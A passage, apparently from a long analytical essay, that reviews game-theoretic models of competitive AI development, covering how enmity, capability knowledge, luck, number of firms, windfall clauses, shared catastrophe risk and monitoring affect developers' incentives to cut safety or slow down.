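| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk differs more between private and public knowledge when capability matters more. At μ = 10, with two teams and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1% if capabilities are private and 10% if they are public. A private race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and there is a 1% chance that both have capabilities below 1. Two strong teams can still have a dangerous race if their capabilities are public and close together, and the chance that any two teams are within 1 of each other is 19%. Private knowledge can be riskier when capability matters less. For example, if *e* and μ are both 0.5, the two-team risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public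 knowledge.

### Testing the assumptions

In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that the paper's lessons for safety depend on its results holding in more realistic models.

Setting *e* to 1 in the winner-take-all case implies that a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success. This is odd, because losing the race might bankrupt a company, but its staff would presumably prefer bankruptcy to extinction. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −400, the first gap is 100 and the second is 500, so *e* is 0.2 even though the loser gets nothing. Five ignorant teams with μ = 2 would then choose complete safety. Developers' choices therefore depend as much on how severe they believe a disaster would be as on the size of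 the prize.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model around this point. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest with a modest amount of luck. Neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a state will keep pausing while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. "Pausing" in this model means developing with complete safety, so a state that pauses can still win, which it could not do under a real ban.

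Another doubtful assumption, which Vinge also made, is that safety work always slows a team down. Some of it probably makes a model more useful, including to the company's own researchers. If teams could reach 0.5 on the safety scale without losing speed, none would go below that level, and the five-team risk would fall from 60% to 50%. Competition would still discourage safety measures that do slow a team down, such as delaying a release for more tests.

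The teams also choose their safety precautions only once, whereas real developers can revise theirs with every new AI system. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium through a series of small cuts to safety, each in response to the others, but they do not model that process. Races that unfold over time need different models, because developers can then also choose how fast to go.

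*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated choices in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

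People made unsafe choices just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind may have had a similar effect, but the evidence for that is weaker. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and the researchers had not planned either test in advance. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

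### Luck, and what the loser does

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version, with a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

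More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also affects whether public knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Public knowledge makes closely matched rivals compete harder, but it also shows rivals who are far apart that they need not compete so hard. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, the calming effect is stronger. Teams that know nothing, even about themselves, are still at least as safe as teams with private knowledge.

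The warning against transparency therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this when a technology is nearly finished or improves on an existing one. A small lead would also matter this much if building AI depended less on luck. In 2026, AI companies' capabilities are partly public and partly private, since companies publish test results for the models they release but hide stronger ones. Secrecy may also do harm that a model in which firms choose only once leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep holding back.

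Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a false belief about being behind can drive a race. But it is weak support for the model, because the model concerns cuts in safety and the United States responded by building more missiles.

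The race becomes more dangerous if the losers' precautions matter as well as the winner's. The original model counts only the winner's, which assumes that the other teams stop work once one team finishes, but losers might also run risky tests or finish their own AI. Consider the two-team race with no knowledge, no luck, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, where the winner's and the loser's safety now count equally. Each team's precautions slow it down as much as before but provide only half of the protection. Safety falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

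Real rivals also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear one more than autocracies do, and find that a cautious state becomes less careful when it races a less cautious one. They also cite earlier work by Stafford and others, which found that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

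### Whether more competitors make it worse

In the 2013 model, adding teams raises the risk if capabilities are known to every team or to none. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat all the others. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a race can be most dangerous with two competitors. In his model, every player ends up with a product, and the player with the fewest restrictions determines the risk for everyone. Slightly loosening restrictions improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, so each player gains less from loosening restrictions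 when there are more competitors. They all settle on the same level of restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict that level can be. If a small advantage is decisive enough, the players drop their restrictions entirely, even if they value victory far less than they fear catastrophe.

A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) used different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that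 a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources can reduce the risk if there are few firms, because they can then increase both safety and speed. Breaking up or merging AI companies is a less reliable way to reduce risk than reducing enmity, because there is disagreement about how the number of firms affects risk, while reducing enmity helps in every version of the basic model.

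### Sharing the prize

One way to reduce enmity is to make losing less painful. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any extreme profits, meaning profits possible only with a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Their main concerns were unemployment and inequality. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

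Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the 2013 model. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, effective enmity becomes

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*)

where *w* measures how little the firms value the donations. At *w* = 0 they value donated money as much as money they keep, and at *w* = 1 they regard it as wasted. The table applies this formula to the race with five firms, *e* = 1, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities.

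| Share of the prize given away | Risk if firms value donations fully | Risk if they value them at 60% | Risk if they value them at nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 56% | 57% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The promise works because the loser also benefits from the donations. If firms think the money is wasted, winning and losing become worse in the same proportion, and the firms compete just as hard. (This assumes that a disaster costs a firm only its share of the prize. If a disaster also did other harm, making the prize smaller would help a little.)

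The giving rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are probably too low to affect the race much. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion gives away $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Giving away that share barely changes the risk in the table. Even a company that earned the world's entire output would give away slightly less than half.

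Companies might accept a stronger clause out of self-interest. The leader with a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1 has a 70% chance of disaster, so it expects only 0.3. If all the firms promise to give away 80% of the prize and value donations at 60% of face value, the runner-up no longer has a reason to overtake, and the leader can choose complete safety. The leader then keeps 0.2 and values the donated 0.8 at 0.48, for a total of 0.68, more than twice what it expected before. The loser gets 0.48 instead of nothing. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous, although a leader that is already completely safe would gain nothing. They suggest the promise should bind only if every competitor signs, so that no firm takes on the burden alone.

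### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible because firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But this argument applies only during the race. Once a firm has won safely, its rivals' behaviour no longer threatens it, and it gains by keeping the money.

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would look for loopholes or break the promise. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* reproduces a 2020 critique by Leike, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion a year on lawyers to escape the clause. That figure assumes the clause takes nearly all of the company's profits. Under the scale O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, the company would have owed less than $3 trillion in 2020, and it would not rationally have spent more than it owed. That is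 still far more than any opponent could spend on enforcement, and a clause strong enough to change the race would be worth more to escape.

American law probably allows a company to make the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to share options, which cost little when a company grants them and can later be worth billions. Courts would judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, which is small if a windfall is unlikely.

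*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause might intensify the race if the chief executive could choose where the donations go. The winner would direct an enormous fortune, possibly to causes the losing chief executives care little about. Giving the board control might not help much, since shareholders could start choosing directors for their views on where the money should go.

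OpenAI's history offers a partial test. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025, long before any investor had reached the limit, OpenAI abolished it in a restructuring that gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The stake may prove valuable, so OpenAI did not simply break its promise, but the restructuring shows that a company can renegotiate such a commitment when it needs to attract investors, which is also when competition is strongest.

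All these legal safeguards assume that a court could still make the winner pay. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court, and rivals who expected this would have no reason to race less hard. The clause is therefore more believable when developers are competing for extraordinary profits than for control of the world.

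## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the speed of the race

Developers have two incentives to go too fast, and sharing the prize would weaken only one of them. The first is the contest for the prize, because a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win. The second, called the hazard externality, is that each developer ignores the part of the danger from its own speed that falls on others. Developers with no interest in beating one another would therefore still go too fast if each one's speed endangered them all.

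Suppose three AI companies, or labs, each have 100 to lose in a catastrophe, and there is no prize for finishing first. A lab can earn an extra 5 by working faster, but this adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The lab expects to lose 3 from the added risk, so it still gains 2 by going faster. The other two labs also expect to lose 3 each, so the lab bears only a third of the total expected loss of 9. If all three go faster, each earns an extra 5 but expects to lose 9. Harm to people outside the three labs comes on top of that.

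### A contest without shared danger

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies almost the reverse case, in which firms compete for a prize but a disaster strikes only the careless firm. A firm that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one and so beats it, but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained. Two firms of the same kind share the prize.

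If both firms are careless, they finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so they do better than two careful firms only if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. When *s* is 1.5, the risk *p* must be below 33%.

Han and colleagues assume that firms copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. Two careful firms or two careless firms split the prize equally, while a careless firm takes all of it from a careful one. Careless firms also win *s* times as fast. If a firm is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness does better when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is above 1, which in this example means a risk *p* below 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, firms therefore learn to be careless even though they would all be better off being careful. With five firms, the upper limit rises to 94%.

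The contest can thus make firms reckless even when they bear the whole risk themselves. This result applies when the prize is close and much larger than the income firms earn along the way. In a long race, careful firms mostly do better. The claim that carelessness is better for everyone at risks below 33% is based only on the firms' own winnings and leaves out the effects on bystanders.

When Han and colleagues let the disaster hit the careful rival too, the results for a short race hardly changed. But in their model a disaster only destroys winnings, and a careful firm that has lost to a careless one has won very little that a disaster could destroy. A catastrophe that killed people or ended the company's independence would harm the losing firm far more.

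### Choosing how fast to go

The economist Li Gan combines the contest and the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs start with AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning, and each finishes when it has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more able. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each lab chooses only its capability share, which stays constant until the lab finishes.

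Four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. But AI also helps with the research, so by the end the same computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the start. Each lab's total computing power doubles every six months. A lab that uses half of it for capability research takes 18 months to finish, and makes half of its progress in the last three months. If it uses only a quarter, it finishes only about four months later, because it has more chips by then.

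Meanwhile, safety knowledge accumulates. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of ability by 64%. The hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the monthly danger of having the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is about 1.39 and the chance is 75%.

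Going more slowly gives a lab more safety knowledge before each dangerous step, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from finishing one month later the "value of a month". At full speed, an extra month reduces *H* by about 0.11 through added knowledge and increases it by about 0.03 through added exposure, so its value is about 0.08, or 8.3% in Gan's more exact figures. The extra month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, the value would be negative because slowing down would only add risk.

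Gan assumes that each month of delay also lowers a lab's expected payoff, by 0.25% because profits arrive later and by another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win. A lab that bore all the hazard it created would therefore wait another month if this reduced *H* by at least 2.75%. Since a lab bears only a third of the hazard, it requires a reduction three times as large, or about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, waiting would not change their chances of winning, and the hazard to all of them would count. The labs would then accept any month of delay that reduced *H* by at least 0.25%.

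| What the labs respond to | Least value for which they wait a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

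Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if the labs first have to bear all the hazard they create, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two incentives multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm needs three times as large a safety benefit to give up the same chance of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

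The common rule in the table is close to a ban on capability research. It still lets the labs finish in under six years because their computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. By the end, 0.06% of their computing power is more than all they had at the start. It's hard to see who would keep paying for so many chips while the labs barely used them to improve their models. The rule also maximises only what the labs stand to gain, so it may not be the best pace for everyone else.

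### Where the figures come from

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 essay on how the American government could slow AI development. The essay says it is highly uncertain how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to control, and offers its figures "for the sake of example". In the example, three companies lead, full-speed development takes a year and a half, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. The essay's guess is that regulation could lower this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Independent assessors would estimate the danger at each company, and the government would cap it at an average of roughly 1% a month. The essay calls even this threshold "enormously high".

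These are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. Gan also had to decide how quickly safety research reduces risk. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the same fall from 75% to 40%, although the AI Futures Project was describing a system of regulation.

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose a strength for the contest that would make them do so, so that strength is not a measurement either. The model therefore cannot show that competition drives labs to that speed. It does show that if labs go that fast when the risk is 75%, the hazard externality and a preference for earlier profits cannot fully explain it. With only those two influences, labs would wait another month whenever that month was worth at least 0.75%, and at that speed it is worth 8.3%.

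Gan's result depends on the contest being much milder than winner-take-all. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets four times as much as each loser. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied has only a 55% chance of winning. If a given lead improved the odds twice as strongly, all three labs would use 95% of their computing power for capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe would rise to 81%. If it improved them half as strongly, the labs would use 8% and the risk would be 49%.

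Gan also tried a lower risk of catastrophe, 25% at full speed. The common rule reduces this to about 4%, and removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality matters slightly more. This is because a month of delay prevents less harm when the danger is smaller, so a weaker contest is enough to explain why the labs don't wait.

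If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the contest no longer explains the labs' speed, because the hazard externality and the preference for earlier profits would push them past the assumed speed without it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race of this kind, which he expects to be more dangerous, but anyone who applies their figures to such a race cannot use his result to blame the contest.

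The fit also fails if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months. Concentrating a 75% risk in fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so labs have more reason to get through the period quickly. If development takes nine months, slowing down near full speed still reduces *H*, but by less than before. Labs facing a 9- or 12-month race still spend all the computing power they can on capability research if the contest is as strong as in the main case.

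The result is also sensitive to how productive safety research is. If this research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumed, the racing labs again go as fast as they can, and the risk rises to 89%.

### What one lab can do by slowing down

When one of Gan's labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab almost stopping its own dangerous project. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

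The restrained lab finishes four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. The table compares one lab's expected payoff in four situations, calculated with Gan's formulas. A lab that survives receives 1 if it loses the race and 4 if it wins.

| One lab's pace | The other two labs | Chance of catastrophe | That lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
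| Common rule | Common rule | 6% | 1.59 |
| Full speed | Common rule | 39% | 2.24 |
| Common rule | Race, with research at 35% | 57% | 0.38 |
| Full speed | Full speed | 75% | 0.48 |

All three labs would be more than three times as well off under the common rule as in the race. But a lab that broke the rule while the others kept it would gain another 41%, even after allowing for a much greater chance that everyone loses everything. A promise to slow down therefore needs a way to detect and punish labs that break it.

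Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single lab can do. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, according to an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The researchers also think a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. His main case lies on the boundary, where rivals don't react to a small change. His figures are therefore a poor guide to whether setting an example works in general, though they show that it can achieve far less than a common rule.

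The number of labs matters in both models. Under Gan's main assumptions, two racing labs spend 11% of their computing power on research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. The risk rises to 75% with three labs and 81% with four. Each extra lab adds a rival to take the prize from and lowers the share of the harm that each lab bears. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each may choose to go more slowly, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

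Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe unless there are so many firms that they race at an expected loss. Limiting access to chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that AI executives who are spending billions on the race might sincerely ask for regulation, because rules that bind every firm reduce what each one gives up by being careful.

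### Sharing discoveries and auditing safety

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. If three labs work separately, one that works faster gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but bears only a third of the harm. If they share everything, its extra work speeds up all three by a third as much, so it gets a third of the benefit and still bears a third of the harm. It therefore weighs the two as the whole industry would.

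Actual open releases are far from this ideal. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that releases an AI model may keep its best research methods private. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can use whatever a company publishes. Gan's model includes no reason for a leading lab to agree to share, and sharing would give away its chance of winning.

In the model, safety audits reduce the risk much less than a common rule on speed, because each lab still has just as much to gain from going faster. Gan applies this to the companies' White House safety accord, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about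 4%. Audits could instead make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace, but they would speed up and bring the risk back to 66%.

Labs would plausibly cancel out part of the safety gain, but probably less of it than the model predicts. Spending 25% on safety and 75% on capability research leaves nothing for serving customers. Gan's model allows this because it leaves out revenue from customers, but a real company would soon have trouble paying for its chips. A company might also stop if an audit revealed a specific danger, which the model cannot represent because its pace is fixed.

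### When holding back prevents nothing

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which slowing down does not reduce the risk, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI instead. He first circulated the argument in December 2025.

Two players are about to deploy AGI. It is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, provided that it is safe, which has probability *p*. Deployment costs *I*, and an unsafe AGI costs each player *D*, no matter who deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

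Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The leader does better than the follower by *pV* − *I*. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out, so its size does not affect the choice between leading and following.

Suppose *V* is 50, *I* is 10, *D* is 500 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader expects to lose 70 and the follower 100. Each player would therefore rather deploy the AGI itself, at an expected loss, than let the other deploy it. If *D* doubles to 1,000, the expected losses rise to 170 and 200, and leading is still better by 30.

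When *D* is 500, a player prefers leading to following if *V* is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5. More dangerous technology therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

A firm considering a risky investment can usually gain by waiting. It learns more, and if a rival goes first and fails, the rival bears the loss. In the AI race Tan describes, the follower suffers as much from the leader's failure as the leader does, so fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to stay at peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back.

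Players who consider themselves safer than their rival have even more reason to hurry. If one player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%, it expects to lose 150 by following. Leading is then better than following by 80 instead of 30, and this difference grows as *D* increases. Tan names Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who have justified moving fast by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals. Each could act on this belief even though they cannot all be right.

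Tan thinks a smaller disaster might not change the players' minds, because the winner would still take everything. In the example, even if an accident halved the estimated chance of safety to 40%, leading would still be worth 10 more than following. But Tan's players can only deploy or follow, and after a serious accident a government might take that choice away from them.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together. Alternatively, a developer could put up a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* for full effect. Tan admits nobody could afford that if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker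 Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) suggests an intermediary that helps labs share computing power and data, and charges them a fee to cover the risk added by faster progress. The scheme would have to begin before progress became too rapid.

Tan's result depends heavily on what each player expects the other to do. He assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will become the follower. If both players in the example wait, neither loses anything, whereas a player who deploys expects to lose 70. A player should therefore deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to deploy if it waits. When *D* is 1,000, this threshold rises to 85%, so a larger catastrophe does deter the players, as long as they have some doubt that the other will deploy. But with *D* at 500, the threshold falls to 47% for a player who thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance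 of being safe and its rival's only 70%.

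## When rivals would slow down together

Tan's two players face a coordination problem. Both can avoid a loss by waiting, and each would wait if it expected the other to. The two firms that skipped their safety tests in a winner-take-all contest were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty or a shared prize that makes racing less attractive, while players in a coordination problem may only need good reason to believe that the other side will stop.

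### How a larger danger changes the game

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 80%. Racing can also cause a catastrophe. The chance of one is 10% if one developer races and 15% if both do, since one racer alone creates most of the danger.

If a catastrophe costs each developer 100, their expected payoffs are as follows, with the row developer's first:

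| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| Developer races | 70, 10 | 35, 35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains 20 by racing if its rival holds back and 25 if its rival races, so both race and end up with 35 instead of 50.

If a catastrophe costs each of them 400, the payoffs change:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
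| Developer holds back | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| Developer races | 40, −20 | −10, −10 |

If one developer races and the other holds back, each now loses 10. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold is 71% if the loss from a catastrophe is 350, and 20% if it is 500. If the loss is above 600, a developer does better by holding back even if its rival races.

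Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence resembles the second table, which they call a trust dilemma. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they think much depends on which game the states are already playing. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have explored both possibilities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model, according to Roussel and colleagues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

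Which table applies depends on the players' beliefs, and rivals may not share them. If one developer puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the other puts it at 400, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second will then race too, although it would have stopped if it could have relied on the first to stop.

It is hard to tell from public statements which game the companies are in. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone did. But that is true of developers in both tables, who prefer 50 each to a race. The tables differ in what a developer would do after a rival had actually stopped.

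### How far firms go when they can see each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits forever, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

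At each moment, a firm compares the growth in its profits with the risk of losing them. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 5% and carry a 3% chance of losing them, the firm continues developing. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the risk overtakes the growth in profits.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point where a firm level with its rival would gain nothing by continuing, even if the rival stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Both will go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started.

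In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time measured in years, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year. Winning customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percentage points. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. Their formulas give a minimum of 1.9 years and a limit of 3.5 years, and in the equilibrium they construct, both firms go to the limit. Perfect observation ends the race there, but by then there has been a 78% chance of disaster, so the race ends much too late for anyone who cares about more than the firms' profits. If the firms shared the market equally whatever their technology, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

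The result also depends on the danger disappearing when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where existing AI remains dangerous. Stopping then prevents only the danger added by the next step, and firms already facing a high risk have less future profit to protect. In the example above, the firms would never stop.

### When a firm cannot see or trust its rival

A company may take months to confirm that a rival has stopped. During that time, the company that stopped first falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If detection is slow enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and they can both race until there is a disaster. If detection is faster, the race ends in every equilibrium, though each company would still prefer the other to stop first.

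In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a disaster has a 63% chance of happening within a year. Stopping together at once is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth 1.18 years. If both firms are certain to be rational, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 years to detect on average. Detection can be that slow and still rule out racing forever because stopping together is worth so much more.

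This changes if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. The table gives the value of each plan in years of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop now, as a rational rival would | Race until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
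|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The second and third columns both assume that a rational rival plans to stop now. When it takes four years to detect that a rival has stopped, waiting for proof is worse than stopping without it, so rational firms can agree to stop together. When detection takes one year, each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first in the hope that the other will follow isn't worthwhile either, so neither stops and they race until disaster. When detection takes three months, the other firm responds soon enough that stopping first is better than racing forever.

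Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good. In this example, however, this happens only if the chance of facing a rational rival is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, rational firms can stop together or one after the other at every detection speed in the table.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Companies that stop can usually start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than AI's full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety, so two firms that start level with safety and advance at the same rate as safety run no risk.

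Suppose safety advances half as fast as AI does at full speed, and that developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's profits and takes 30 points off its rival's. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5%, with no danger, if both develop only as fast as safety advances. Both therefore prefer the slower pace if racing carries a hazard of more than 5% a year.

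If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to half speed, but it gives up 20 points of growth. So it will keep racing unless the hazard is above 20% a year.

| Hazard while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

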